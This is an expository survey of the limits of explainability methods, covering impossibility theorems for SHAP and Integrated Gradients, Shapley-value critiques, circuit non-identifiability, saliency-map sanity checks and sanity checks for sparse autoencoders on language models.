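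Someone who ignores the explanation and tosses a coin has a specificity and a sensitivity of 0.5. Someone who always rejects has 0 and 1. All such guessing satisfies $\mathrm{Spec}=1-\mathrm{Sens}$, so an attribution is useful for the test only if some rule does better. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, under the conditions below, no rule does:

$$\mathrm{Spec}(h)\le 1-\mathrm{Sens}(h).$$

The theorem applies only to attribution methods that satisfy both the completeness axiom and linearity. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the attribution its own function would get alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients satisfy both axioms, though Integrated Gradients needs a mild smoothness condition. Plain gradients and LIME don't, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

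Two further assumptions about the setting are that the feature can vary around its current value and that the baseline includes some values outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. If the feature is income, one training example with a sufficiently different income satisfies the second assumption.

The other assumption is that the class of possible models is rich. It must contain models that match the model's behaviour near the input, whatever that is, and continue elsewhere in straight-line pieces. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy this assumption, but linear models don't, because their behaviour near one point fixes their behaviour everywhere. These attributions do give the right answer for linear models.

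### The same attribution for opposite models

The model $f(t)=2t^2-t$ outputs 1 at $t=1$. If the baseline is $+\sqrt{0.75}$ or $-\sqrt{0.75}$ with equal probability, $t^2$ is always 0.75 and $t$ averages zero, so the average baseline output is $2\times0.75=1.5$. Because the model has only one feature, completeness requires that feature's attribution to be $1-1.5=-0.5$.

A user might take this negative number to mean that increasing the feature lowers the output. But the slope is $4t-1$, which is $+3$ at $t=1$, so a small increase raises it. The straight line $1.5-0.5t$ makes a useful comparison:

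| Model | Output at $t=1$ | Average on the baseline | Attribution | Slope at $t=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2t^2-t$ | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 | +3 |
| $1.5-0.5t$ | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The prediction and the attribution are the same for both models, so any rule for interpreting them must treat the models identically. Suppose the rule rejects "a small increase raises the output" with probability $r$. The rule's specificity is at most $1-r$ because of the curve, and its sensitivity is at most $r$ because of the line, so the two sum to at most 1.

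The general proof constructs such pairs for any question about local behaviour. It starts with any desired behaviour near the input and any chosen attribution. It then adds a straight piece outside the neighbourhood and tilts it until the average over the baseline produces that attribution. Tilting this piece changes nothing near the input. With several features, linearity allows this to be done separately for each one.

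Bilodeau and colleagues concede that any summary will be the same for some pairs of different models. They make the stronger claim that one can always find two models that share an attribution but differ in exactly the behaviour the user wants to test. Models that behave identically near the input can also have completely different attributions.

People do draw such conclusions in practice. In a study of cancer trials that Bilodeau and colleagues cite, Liu and colleagues treated eligibility criteria with Shapley values near zero as having no effect on the trial's measured benefit. The theorem as stated doesn't cover this case, because a criterion has only two settings, applied or dropped, and the theorem needs more than a few. But the inference can still fail. Suppose a model outputs 1 when two switches are in the same position and 0 otherwise. If both switches are on and the baseline is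 both off, the output is 1 in either case, so the attributions must sum to zero. The switches are interchangeable, so the Shapley method gives each of them zero. Yet flipping either switch alone changes the output to 0.

### From the worst case to trained networks

One objection is that training doesn't select for models that make an explanation method fail, so a rule that fails only on strange models might still work well on the models people use.

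Bilodeau and colleagues first address how often such failures occur by averaging over a family of models. They consider the models $at^n-t$ for a fixed $n\ge2$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. For suitable baselines, the sign of the attribution at $t=1$ differs from the sign of the slope at least a quarter of the time. With $n=2$ and the baseline used above, the attribution is positive only when $a>4$, while the slope is positive when $a>0.5$. About 31% of draws fall between these two thresholds. This shows that failures needn't be rare among simple polynomials, but it doesn't establish how often they occur in trained networks.

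They therefore ran experiments on five tabular datasets (wine origin, credit approval, chess outcomes, protein location in *E. coli*, and the age of abalone) and three image datasets (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10). They trained ten networks on each dataset and examined 20 test examples per network. To find the right answer for a feature, they moved it up and down by up to 10% of its range, held the other features fixed, and recorded the outputs.

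One task was algorithmic recourse, which is advice on what a person could change to get a better decision. For this task, Bilodeau and colleagues asked whether increasing the feature gave a higher average output than decreasing it. The other task was to detect spurious features, which should have no bearing on the prediction. For this one, they asked whether changing the feature moved the output by an unusually large amount. They then checked how well the attributions predicted the answers, using 40 different cut-offs.

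SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Changing the baseline for Integrated Gradients affected the results, but users had no way to know in advance which baseline to choose. Gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) sometimes did much better on tabular data. On images, every method was close to random guessing.

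The tabular results are more worrying than the image results for someone explaining a loan decision. In the image experiments, Bilodeau and colleagues treated each pixel as a separate feature and tested a sample of ten. People usually read a saliency map for larger regions, such as the animal or the snow behind it, so the image results are weaker evidence about how well the maps work in ordinary use.

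The experiments also test only small changes to one feature. Someone who wants to compare an applicant with the average applicant can still use SHAP.

### Small changes and direct queries

Bilodeau and colleagues also show how to answer the questions that can't be answered with SHAP. If the change to the input is small enough, the gradient is sufficient. SHAP and Integrated Gradients are unreliable even for tiny changes, because they still depend on the model's behavior at the baseline.

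How small is "small enough" depends on how quickly the model's slope changes, since a function can be flat at the input and have a steep bump just beside it. Bilodeau and colleagues state their result with one radius for a whole class of models, but this requires some limit on how quickly slopes change within the class. Without that limit, a user can't tell from the gradient how far from the input it is safe to move.

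For larger changes, they recommend running the model on many altered inputs. Suppose that the output can change by at most $L$ times the change in any input. The user wants to know whether moving $p$ features by up to $\delta$ can raise the output by $\varepsilon$. If it can, the model can't drop back immediately, so there must be a whole region of inputs with a raised output. After $n$ random queries, the chance of having hit it is

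$$\mathrm{Sens}=1-\left(1-\left(\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^{p}\right)^{n},$$

and the test never raises a false alarm.

Bilodeau and colleagues give the example of a watermark made of ten pixels. With $L=1$, a 5% change in the pixels and a 1% change in the output, they estimate that a sensitivity of about 90% requires roughly 20,000 queries. The same formula gives five queries for a single feature and about 200 million for 20 features. They prove that no other way of choosing queries can do much better in the worst case.

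Direct querying is therefore practical for an applicant who asks about her income, but infeasible for someone who wants to know about every combination of pixels. This also means that part of the case against SHAP is that it wastes computing time, because it runs the model many times when that time could have gone into answering the applicant's question.

Querying works when every model in the class has limited slopes, but the impossibility proof still applies to SHAP and Integrated Gradients under that condition.

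### What a missing feature means

Shapley values have further problems, however they are used. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) identifies two ways to define the model's expected output when some features are unknown, and argues that both cause problems.

The conditional version fills in missing features with values that are realistic given the known ones. If the bank knows only that an applicant earns £30,000, this version averages the model's predictions over the debt ratios of people who earn about £30,000. This can give credit to a feature the model never uses, because it helps to predict one the model does use. Some researchers want this, because it could reveal that postcode is standing in for race. Others think it absurd to give a feature credit when changing it doesn't affect the model's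 output.

The interventional version draws the missing values independently of the known ones, so it never gives credit to a feature that has no effect. But it runs the model on inputs that can't occur. Kumar and colleagues describe a dataset whose third feature is always the product of the first two. Holding those two fixed and drawing the third independently produces inputs that almost all break this rule. The model wasn't trained on such inputs, yet its outputs for them affect the explanation. Slack and colleagues exploited this in 2020 to make discriminatory models look fair.

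The commonly used SHAP software computes the interventional version, although Lundberg and Lee originally defined SHAP with the conditional one. Bilodeau and colleagues prove their result for the interventional version. They expect a similar result for the conditional version but say it would need a different proof.

With conditional values, the choice of which features to include can change the attributions. In the earlier example of the product $x_1x_2$ at $(1,1)$, each of the two fair bits received 0.375. If a third feature is added that is an exact copy of $x_2$, Kumar and colleagues' formulas give 0.417 to $x_1$ and 0.167 each to $x_2$ and its copy. Together, $x_2$ and its copy get 0.333, less than $x_2$ had alone, even though the copy adds no information and the model makes the same predictions. If $x_2$ were a protected characteristic and the copy a harmless-looking proxy, two auditors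 could report different numbers for the same model because only one had included both columns.

Kumar and colleagues discuss a proposed repair that uses causal knowledge. If $x_2$ causes its copy, the method can give all the credit to $x_2$, which restores the original numbers. This requires knowing which feature causes which, and they consider the method's sensitivity to this knowledge a significant limitation.

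Correlated features also make rankings unstable. In a simulation from *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), two correlated features had equal effects on the outcome, and their order flipped close to half the time. That isn't very troubling in itself, because features with equal effects have no correct order and should be reported as tied. But when the effects differed by 0.10, the order still flipped 48% of the time with one version of SHAP and 34% with another. The 34% figure comes from the software's interventional mode, which only approximates the theoretical method.

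*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), by Huang and Marques-Silva, criticizes Shapley values on different grounds. Its proofs use classifiers with yes-or-no features and treat every possible value of the missing features as equally likely. The dispute is about what it means for a feature to matter, which an invented example in the same setting illustrates.

Suppose a bank lends to anyone who has collateral or has never missed a payment. An applicant who has missed a payment but has collateral gets the loan, and her missed payment doesn't affect the decision. If all four combinations of collateral and payment history are equally likely, the Shapley values are $+0.375$ for the collateral and $-0.125$ for the missed payment. A critic can fairly object that the missed payment gets a negative value despite being irrelevant to her result. A defender can reply that a missed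 payment does reduce the chance of a loan when collateral is unknown, and that Shapley values are designed to include this case.

I don't think more mathematics could settle that argument, because the two sides are answering different questions. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) takes this view and sorts attribution methods by the choices behind them, such as what a feature's absence means, what the input is compared with, and which path connects the two. Stating those choices would prevent some misreadings, but it wouldn't help an applicant if none of the choices fits their question.

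### Recourse and stability

Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven proved in 2022 that keeping explanations stable can conflict with giving useful advice on how to change a model's decision (recourse). As Bilodeau and colleagues describe the result, attribution methods that vary continuously with the input can fail at points where the best direction for recourse switches.

In a simple example, a lender approves loan requests of up to £40,000, which it considers low-risk, and requests of at least £60,000, for which it demands security. It refuses everything in between. Someone who asks for £49,000 should ask for less, and someone who asks for £51,000 should ask for more. If a negative attribution means "less" and a positive one means "more", a continuous attribution must pass through zero somewhere between those two amounts. An applicant who requests the amount where it is zero gets no advice, though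 she could get a loan by asking for either less or more.

The result assumes that the explanation is a single continuous set of numbers. A lender could avoid the conflict by listing both options, or by accepting that the advice will change abruptly. The result is also narrower than Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem, which applies at any input if the class of models is rich enough. But a simple policy like the lender's is enough for Fokkema and colleagues' argument, which doesn't require an unusual model.

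### When an explanation narrows the possibilities

Bilodeau and colleagues ask whether an attribution can answer a particular question, while Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, ask whether an explanation gives the recipient any substantial information about the model at all. The 2025 paper covers gradients, SHAP, counterfactuals and anchors (rules such as "income below £35,000" that describe a region where the model mostly gives the same answer).

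Imagine a user who knows that the model $f$ belongs to some class $\mathcal F$. First she learns its prediction at $x_0$, which leaves the set $\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}$ of models that make the same prediction. Then she receives the explanation, which leaves the smaller set $\mathcal F_{\text{explain}}$. Ruling out a few odd models isn't enough. Günther and colleagues call an explanation informative only if it reduces the Rademacher complexity of the set,

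$$R_n(\mathcal F)=\mathbb E\,\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i f(x_i),$$

where the $x_i$ are random inputs and each $\sigma_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$ by the toss of a coin. The quantity measures how well the models in the set can fit random labels. If they can fit them as well after the explanation as before, the explanation hasn't restricted what the model does elsewhere.

For a linear model, the gradient is as informative as possible, because the prediction and gradient at a single point determine the whole function. If the model also has tiny, steep wiggles around the line, the gradient at any point may reflect only a wiggle, so it is no longer informative even though the model's predictions stay close to the line.

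The same pattern holds for the other methods:

| Explanation | Not informative when the model may be | Informative when |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function | slopes are limited and change slowly |
| SHAP | a decision tree of any depth | the tree's depth is limited |
| Ordinary counterfactual | a tree of any depth, or any continuous function | the tree's depth is limited |
| Nearest possible counterfactual | – | always, for the classes studied |

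The counterfactual in the last line comes with a guarantee that no smaller change would alter the decision. It is much more informative because it describes a whole region where the decision stays the same. Practical search methods don't provide this guarantee, but Günther and colleagues suggest that developers could supply similar information by stating how far from the input an explanation remains valid.

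These results are easy to over-read because the word "uninformative" is misleading. SHAP is uninformative in this sense even for a sum of one-feature trees of unlimited depth, although it recovers each feature's contribution to that sum exactly (relative to its average). The explanation implies almost nothing about other inputs. Similarly, it may be true that our applicant would get the loan with an income of £45,000, but without some restriction on the model, she can't conclude that £46,000 would also be enough. That is a real defect, but she might still reasonably want to know that £45,000 would be enough.

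Günther and colleagues anticipate the objection that a local explanation need only account for one decision. They reply that the methods probe the model at other inputs, and that judging a method requires looking at how its explanations for different inputs relate to each other. This is a good answer for an auditor, who wants to know how the model treats people generally, but it is less convincing for an applicant who wants to understand a single refusal.

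The more promising defence is that real models aren't arbitrary functions. Günther and colleagues cite accurate image classifiers whose gradients change slowly, which suggests that useful models may belong to a class where gradients are informative. But they count an explanation as informative if it reduces complexity at all, so a model in such a class may still not have useful explanations. They acknowledge that they can't yet measure how much information an explanation provides. Someone would also have to verify that the bank's model belongs to the class.

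Their framework implies that a language model's written explanation, however plausible, is uninformative if it would be the same whatever the model had computed, because it then can't rule out any model. The theorems about attributions don't otherwise apply to a chain of thought, which has no baseline and no numbers to add up.

### Many circuits for one behaviour

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability can look inside a network and switch off its parts, so they have much more evidence than a list of attributions. They face a different problem, which is that the evidence may fit several incompatible explanations equally well. Statisticians call this a problem of identifiability.

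Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* on networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Researchers can look for a mechanism in two main ways. They can find a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then interpret its parts, or propose an algorithm and look for places where the network might implement it.

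Méloux and colleagues tried two ways of explaining a network that computes XOR, and neither gave a unique answer. They first looked for circuits and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. Each circuit had on average about 536 consistent interpretations as logic gates, or 45,543 in total. They then started from algorithms and tested only two candidates. Both matched the network perfectly under interventions on its internal values, and there were 159 ways to map them onto its units.

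As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first search. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates.

Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that these networks are very different from a language model. They also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. Each of these extends to a circuit for the whole network only if the earlier layers also contain a valid circuit, and the researchers couldn't check whether they do.

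*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a small example in which the usual remedy, preferring the smallest circuit, doesn't work. Two units, $A$ and $B$, each copy an input that is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. If either unit is removed (by setting it to 0), the other still reproduces the output. The smallest-circuit rule therefore leaves a tie between $A$ alone and $B$ alone, and both answers are wrong because the network uses both units.

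A better experiment can distinguish between these circuits. If we set the input to 0 and force $B$ to 1, the real network outputs 1, but the circuit that contains only $A$ outputs 0. Forcing $A$ to 1 rules out the other small circuit, leaving only the circuit with both units. So non-identifiability sometimes results from weak tests rather than a permanent limit. This is a considerable advantage over attribution. Once a method has reduced a model to a few numbers, the missing information can't be recovered from them, whereas someone with the network can run another experiment.

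The tie also matters in practice. An engineer who found the circuit through $A$ and disabled it to stop some unwanted behaviour would see no change, because $B$ would still produce it.

Research from 2026 suggests that larger models have the same problem to some degree. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports non-identifiability in Pythia language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests every subset of particular groups of neurons in language models from three families. Alternative groups were common when a model was unsure of its answer, and less common but still present when it was confident. This is more encouraging than the XOR results.

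Having alternative explanations may not matter much if they differ only in detail. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) cites Bayat Makou and colleagues, who found that circuits with different structures carried out the same computation. A researcher could then misidentify the components involved but still describe the computation correctly. Méloux and colleagues also point out that someone who wants only to predict or control a model may be content with any explanation that lets them do so. Physicists get identical predictions from two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world quite differently.

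*Explanation Multiplicity* considers what happens when a company files a circuit with a regulator as evidence about its model. It varies seven choices that an analyst could reasonably make and concludes that the evidence is not robust to these changes. If two competent analysts can produce different accounts of the same model, the company can file the one it prefers.

Earlier work had found that paraphrasing the prompts could change the circuit that a common search method returned. *Certified Circuits* (2026) offers a partial remedy, a procedure that certifies that a circuit will stay the same under limited changes to the data used to find it. This would deal with accidental variation, but a stable answer may not be the only one. In the two-unit example, a search that always returned $A$ would be stable and would still miss $B$.

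Most of this evidence concerns circuits made of a network's own components. Researchers now often build circuits from sparse autoencoder features instead, and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* leaves open whether those circuits are closer to being unique.

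## Tests with randomized networks and planted causes

Bilodeau and colleagues tested explanations by changing the input and observing how the model responded. In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues proposed two tests, which they called sanity checks, that instead change the model and check whether the explanation changes. If a saliency map highlights the same pixels after someone has replaced a network's learned weights with random numbers, those pixels can't show what the network learned.

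Saliency maps need checking because some look strikingly like the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network. Given a photograph of a bird, an edge detector outlines the bird. A viewer who expects the network to recognise birds by their shape may take the outline as evidence that it does.

### Random weights and random labels

Adebayo and colleagues used Inception v3, a large image classifier trained on ImageNet photographs, and smaller networks trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. In the weight test, they replaced a network's weights with random ones, block by block from the output end, until no learned weights remained. This took 17 steps for Inception. After each step they recomputed the saliency map for the same image and compared it with the original. They also randomized a single layer while leaving the others intact.

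For the label test, they trained a new network on data with shuffled labels. It reached more than 95% accuracy on the training examples by memorising them, but did no better than guessing on new ones. They then compared its saliency maps with those of a properly trained network. If a map meant to explain a diagnosis from a CT scan looks the same when the network is trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it can't be explaining the relationship between scans and diagnoses.

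They measured similarity in four ways. Two were rank correlations, which compare how two maps rank the pixels. One used the signed attributions and the other used their absolute values. The third measure, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares small patches of the maps, and the fourth compares the directions of their edges. All four measures averaged close to zero between real maps and random noise.

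| Method | How it produces a map | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Takes the slope of the class score for each pixel | Changed substantially: passed |
| GradCAM | Combines the last convolutional layer's feature maps, weighted by their average gradients | Changed: passed |
| Guided Backpropagation | Takes the gradient, but discards negative values at each unit on the way back | Hardly changed when the weights were random: failed |
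| Guided GradCAM | Multiplies the two previous maps together | Hardly changed when the weights were random: failed |
| Integrated Gradients | Multiplies averaged gradients by the distance from a baseline image | Kept its appearance, but its signs scrambled |

In the most worrying example, Adebayo and colleagues examined a network that estimates a child's age from an X-ray of the bones. Guided Backpropagation produced almost the same picture for the trained network as for one with completely random weights. A radiologist who found the first picture convincing would have been just as convinced by the second, even though the random network had learned nothing.

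Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. After several blocks of Inception were randomized, the bird from the input image was still visible in the explanation. This happens because the method multiplies each pixel's averaged gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline. In an MNIST image, the background is as black as the usual baseline, so every background pixel gets a score of zero whatever the weights are. The digit shows up because only its pixels can get a nonzero score.

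With signs included, however, the rank correlation for Inception dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers became random. Signs can make a large difference. Suppose four pixels have attributions of 0.4, −0.3, 0.2 and −0.1, and after randomization they have 0.4, 0.3, −0.2 and −0.1. The absolute values are identical, so their rank correlation is 1, but the rank correlation of the signed values is only 0.2.

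Sundararajan and Taly replied that Integrated Gradients passes the test if one compares signed attributions. They are right about the numbers, but the reply doesn't help someone who sees a map drawn with absolute values, because that map leaves out the signs, which are what changed. Even when positive and negative values were shown in different colours, the digit remained visible in the maps for networks trained on random labels.

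### Does the verdict depend on the task?

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) argued that the choice of images could have caused the failures. An MNIST image contains only a digit. If even an untrained network responds mainly to the digit, correct maps for the untrained and trained networks will both highlight it, so their similarity is not evidence for or against the saliency method.

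To separate these possibilities, they designed tasks in which a trained network should respond to a different part of the image from an untrained one. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect the deletion. In another, they placed two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from a particular group. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the espresso when applied to the trained network and both pictures when applied to a random one. The plain gradient did the same, so the check gave no reason to prefer one method to the other.

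The evidence consists of example maps rather than similarity scores, but a few clear examples are enough to refute the claim that Guided Backpropagation never depends on the weights. However, these examples come from a specially designed task, and they give a radiologist little reason to trust an X-ray map that stays the same when the network is replaced.

Chaszczewicz (2023) sensibly concludes in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* that a failed check applies to a particular combination of method, network and task. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) found the same kind of dependence in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, testing four saliency methods on three object-detection networks. They scored by eye how much the maps changed under randomization. Guided Backpropagation scored 7 for EfficientDet-D0 but 1 for Faster R-CNN.

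A simple explanation for the high score is that EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLU units, which turn negative numbers into zero. Guided Backpropagation modifies the gradient only at those units, so without them it becomes an ordinary gradient. With 15 images and partly subjective scoring, the study is weak evidence of how often checks fail, but it shows that a method's name alone doesn't predict whether it will pass.

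### What partial randomization leaves behind

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, objected to using the size of the change as a measure of quality. One problem lies in SSIM, which multiplies two fractions. The first compares the average value of a patch $A$ of the original map with that of the corresponding patch $B$ of the new one. The second measures how closely the two patches vary together:

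$$\frac{2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)+c}{\mathrm{Var}(A)+\mathrm{Var}(B)+c},$$

where $c$ is a constant. If both patches are independent noise, the covariance is zero and this fraction is small. A method that returned random dots, ignoring both the image and the network, would therefore do extremely well on the sanity check. Gradients in deep networks are noisy, so some of their apparent advantage may come from the noise.

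The other problem is that randomizing a network from the top down leaves its lower layers intact for most of the test. If the lower layers don't respond to the smooth surface of a lake, changing the upper layers can't make the network respond to it, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank before and after randomization. Binder and colleagues also proved that inputs with large activations tend to keep their influence. If one group of inputs to a unit has activations at least ten times larger than another group of the same size, their theorem gives at most about a 3% chance that random weights make the weaker group contribute more.

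Some networks also have skip connections, which copy activations past a layer. When Binder and colleagues randomized single layers of such a network, its scores for 1,000 classes remained clearly correlated with the originals. The model had changed less than users of the test assume, so a faithful explanation should also change less.

They then compared the methods with a different test. In each of 1,000 ImageNet images, they blurred the 30 regions ranked highest in each method's map and recorded how far the network's score fell. Guided Backpropagation did substantially better than the gradient and Integrated Gradients, reversing the order from the sanity checks. This is evidence that Guided Backpropagation finds regions the network needs, but not that it depends much on the network's weights. Blurring removes edges and texture, so an edge detector might also do well.

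Both groups of critics accept the basic idea of the check. Binder and colleagues recommend using it as a yes-or-no test of whether randomization affects the explanation, without ranking the methods that pass. Passing means little, because random noise also passes, but a failure is informative when it occurs on the network and task someone cares about, especially after complete randomization. Intact lower layers can't explain the X-ray maps, because the random network in that example had no learned layers left.

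### Planted causes

A sanity check can reveal that an explanation ignores the model, but not whether an explanation that responds to the model is right. Testing that requires a known right answer. An experimenter can create one by training a network to rely on a chosen feature, then check whether the explanation reveals it. Yona and Greenfeld used tasks of this kind, and both gradient methods highlighted the correct object. But they knew which objects to look for, and a developer looking for hidden faults usually doesn't.

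Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this harder case. They added artificial signals to image datasets, trained models that verifiably relied on them, and asked whether explanations would reveal the signal to someone who didn't know what it was. They tried feature attribution, concept activation and training-point ranking. Concept activation measures how strongly a model's internal response is related to a concept the user supplies. Training-point ranking lists the training examples that mattered most for a prediction.

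None of the methods tested was effective when the user didn't know the signal in advance, and they did especially badly with signals that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. This is to be expected, because a heat map can only show locations. If it highlights the background, the developer can't tell whether the network is responding to an object there or to the blur. Ribeiro and colleagues had anticipated this difficulty with their example of sepia photographs.

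Feature attributions also sometimes indicated that a model depended on a spurious signal when it didn't. A developer who believed such an attribution might discard a sound model or retrain it unnecessarily.

These results weaken the usual argument that explanations are good for debugging. A developer who already suspects the word "portable" on an X-ray can cover the word and run the network again. Explanations would be most valuable for causes that nobody has thought of, but they were ineffective for those causes in the 2022 paper. This is consistent with LIME's success with the newsgroup classifier, where the suspicious features were words that any reader could recognise as irrelevant.

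*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic. It proposes a way to compare how well all types of explanation detect unknown spurious correlations, and according to its title, some "may be effective" at this. But even if a statistical comparison finds a trace of the planted signal in the explanations, a person still has to notice and interpret it.

### Sparse autoencoders on untrained language models

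Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the weight test to sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a language model's activations as a few active features. They trained autoencoders on the activations of Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, then did the same for copies of each model that had random weights. In one kind of copy, the random weights had the same mean and variance as the originals. In another, only the embeddings (the numbers that represent each input word or word fragment) kept their learned values.

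They then measured how easy the features were to interpret. For 100 features from each autoencoder, a large language model read texts that activated the feature and wrote a description of it. A language model used the description to judge whether words marked in new texts activated the feature. The feature got a high score if these judgments were correct.

In many settings, the scores for trained and random models were similar, and for the largest Pythia model they overlapped. To check that the score could fall, Heap and colleagues also fed a trained model fresh noise in place of each word's embedding, so that no word had a consistent representation. The score then fell nearly to chance.

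This control suggests that features can score highly even when the model has learned nothing. A random network still processes the same word in roughly the same way each time, so an autoencoder can find a feature that responds only to "Tuesday", for example. Such a feature scores highly because it is very easy to describe, which is what the score measures.

Heap and colleagues did find a measure that separated the models. For each feature, they calculated how its activation was spread over different words and took the entropy

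$$H=-\sum_t p_t\log_2 p_t,$$

where $p_t$ is the share of the activation that falls on word $t$. A feature that responds to one word has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight words has an entropy of 3. In trained models the entropy rose in later layers, where one would expect more abstract features. In random models it tended to stay low.

So this result differs from the failure of Guided Backpropagation, which gave nearly the same explanation for a trained network and a random one. The autoencoders gave different features for the two, but the scores were similar, which is mainly a failure of the score. The autoencoder may even have described the random model correctly, since a random model mostly responds to individual words.

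The finding also has limits. The gap between trained and random models was wider for the smallest Pythia models, and earlier work on one-layer models had found that the scores distinguished trained models from random ones well. Heap and colleagues tested only one family of language models, and they state that they don't claim autoencoders learn nothing more from a trained model than from a random one.

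### Partly random autoencoders

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomized part of the autoencoder. An autoencoder has an encoder, which decides when each feature is active, and a decoder, which gives each feature a direction in the space of activations. They trained three handicapped versions:

- **Frozen decoder:** the directions are random and never change.
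- **Frozen encoder:** random weights determine what each feature responds to, and training adjusts only the threshold and the directions.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each direction may move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

If the usual measures show that an autoencoder has learned meaningful features, a fully trained one should easily outscore the randomized baselines. The measures included probing, where a single feature is used to classify texts by a concept such as sentiment, and causal editing, where a researcher replaces the feature values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". Ideally, the language model then places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language.

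The results below are for one common type of autoencoder, BatchTopK, on layer 12 of the language model Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three training runs:

| Measure | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance (1 is perfect reconstruction) | 0.852 | 0.785 | 0.570 | 0.475 |
| Probing with one feature (0.5 is chance) | 0.721 | 0.659 | 0.692 | 0.638 |
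| Probing with five features | 0.849 | 0.723 | 0.797 | 0.731 |
| Causal editing | 0.720 | 0.728 | 0.554 | 0.641 |

In a single run, the soft-frozen version also nearly matched the fully trained one on automated interpretability (0.88 against 0.90). Korznikov and colleagues say that the baselines match fully trained autoencoders. But their headline figures use the best baseline for each measure, and no single baseline comes close to the fully trained autoencoders on every measure.

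The significance tests are less favourable to the baselines than the summary is. The fully trained versions were significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on single-feature probing and 20 of 30 on editing. These comparisons covered two types of autoencoder, two layers of Gemma and one of Llama-3-8B. With only three runs per version, a non-significant difference is weak evidence that two versions are equally good. But many of the significant differences were against the weaker baselines. Against the soft-frozen decoder, the fully trained versions were significantly better at probing in two of six comparisons and at editing in none.

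The gaps look larger when scores are measured from chance (0.5) instead of zero. On layer 12 of Gemma, the best baseline achieved 87% of the fully trained autoencoder's advantage over chance in single-feature probing. The largest gap was on layer 19, where the other type of autoencoder scored 0.813 and its best baseline scored 0.736. That gap is 9.5% of the autoencoder's score but about a quarter of its advantage over chance.

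The editing scores provide a useful comparison only on layer 12. They average how often the targeted fact changes and how often other facts stay the same. An edit that does nothing never changes the target but leaves the other facts alone, so it should score about 0.5. On layer 19 of Gemma and on Llama, even the fully trained autoencoders scored only 0.51 to 0.53. One frozen version on Llama reconstructed nothing and classified texts at chance, yet it scored 0.485. Scores in these settings are close because the edits barely worked with any of the autoencoders.

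It's also debatable how random the strongest baseline is. In the 2,304-dimensional space of Gemma's activations, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any particular feature. A vector that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can reach a similarity of about 0.6 with that feature, because $0.8^2+0.6^2=1$, which leaves considerable room for learning. Korznikov and colleagues partly address this by tightening the limit to 0.95, which allows a similarity of only about 0.31. Under the tighter limit, the editing score fell from 0.728 to 0.681 and the probing score from 0.659 to 0.637.

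The encoder is still trained in both versions with a restricted decoder. Probing and automated interpretability mainly measure when a feature is active, so freezing the decoder doesn't remove what they measure. Freezing the encoder is a fairer test of these methods, and that version did worse. Only about 30% of its features had an interpretability score above 0.7, though it is notable that any did. With more than 70,000 features to choose from, a few will match a concept by chance, so a few convincing examples are poor evidence that training produced them.

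### Steering and the search for unknown features

Researchers can also ask whether sparse autoencoders are useful without settling what the autoencoders have learned. One possible use is steering, which means changing a language model's activations while it runs to push its output towards a concept. *AxBench* (Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared sparse autoencoders with other steering methods and reported in its title that "even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders". Korznikov and colleagues cite it together with a 2025 report in which Google DeepMind's interpretability team described negative results on practical tasks and said it was giving research on sparse autoencoders lower priority.

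This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use autoencoders to control a model. But steering starts with a concept the researcher already has in mind, and an autoencoder could do worse in that comparison and still find concepts that nobody was looking for, which is the use that *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* recommends. Testing this use requires data whose true features are known, as in the experiments with planted signals.

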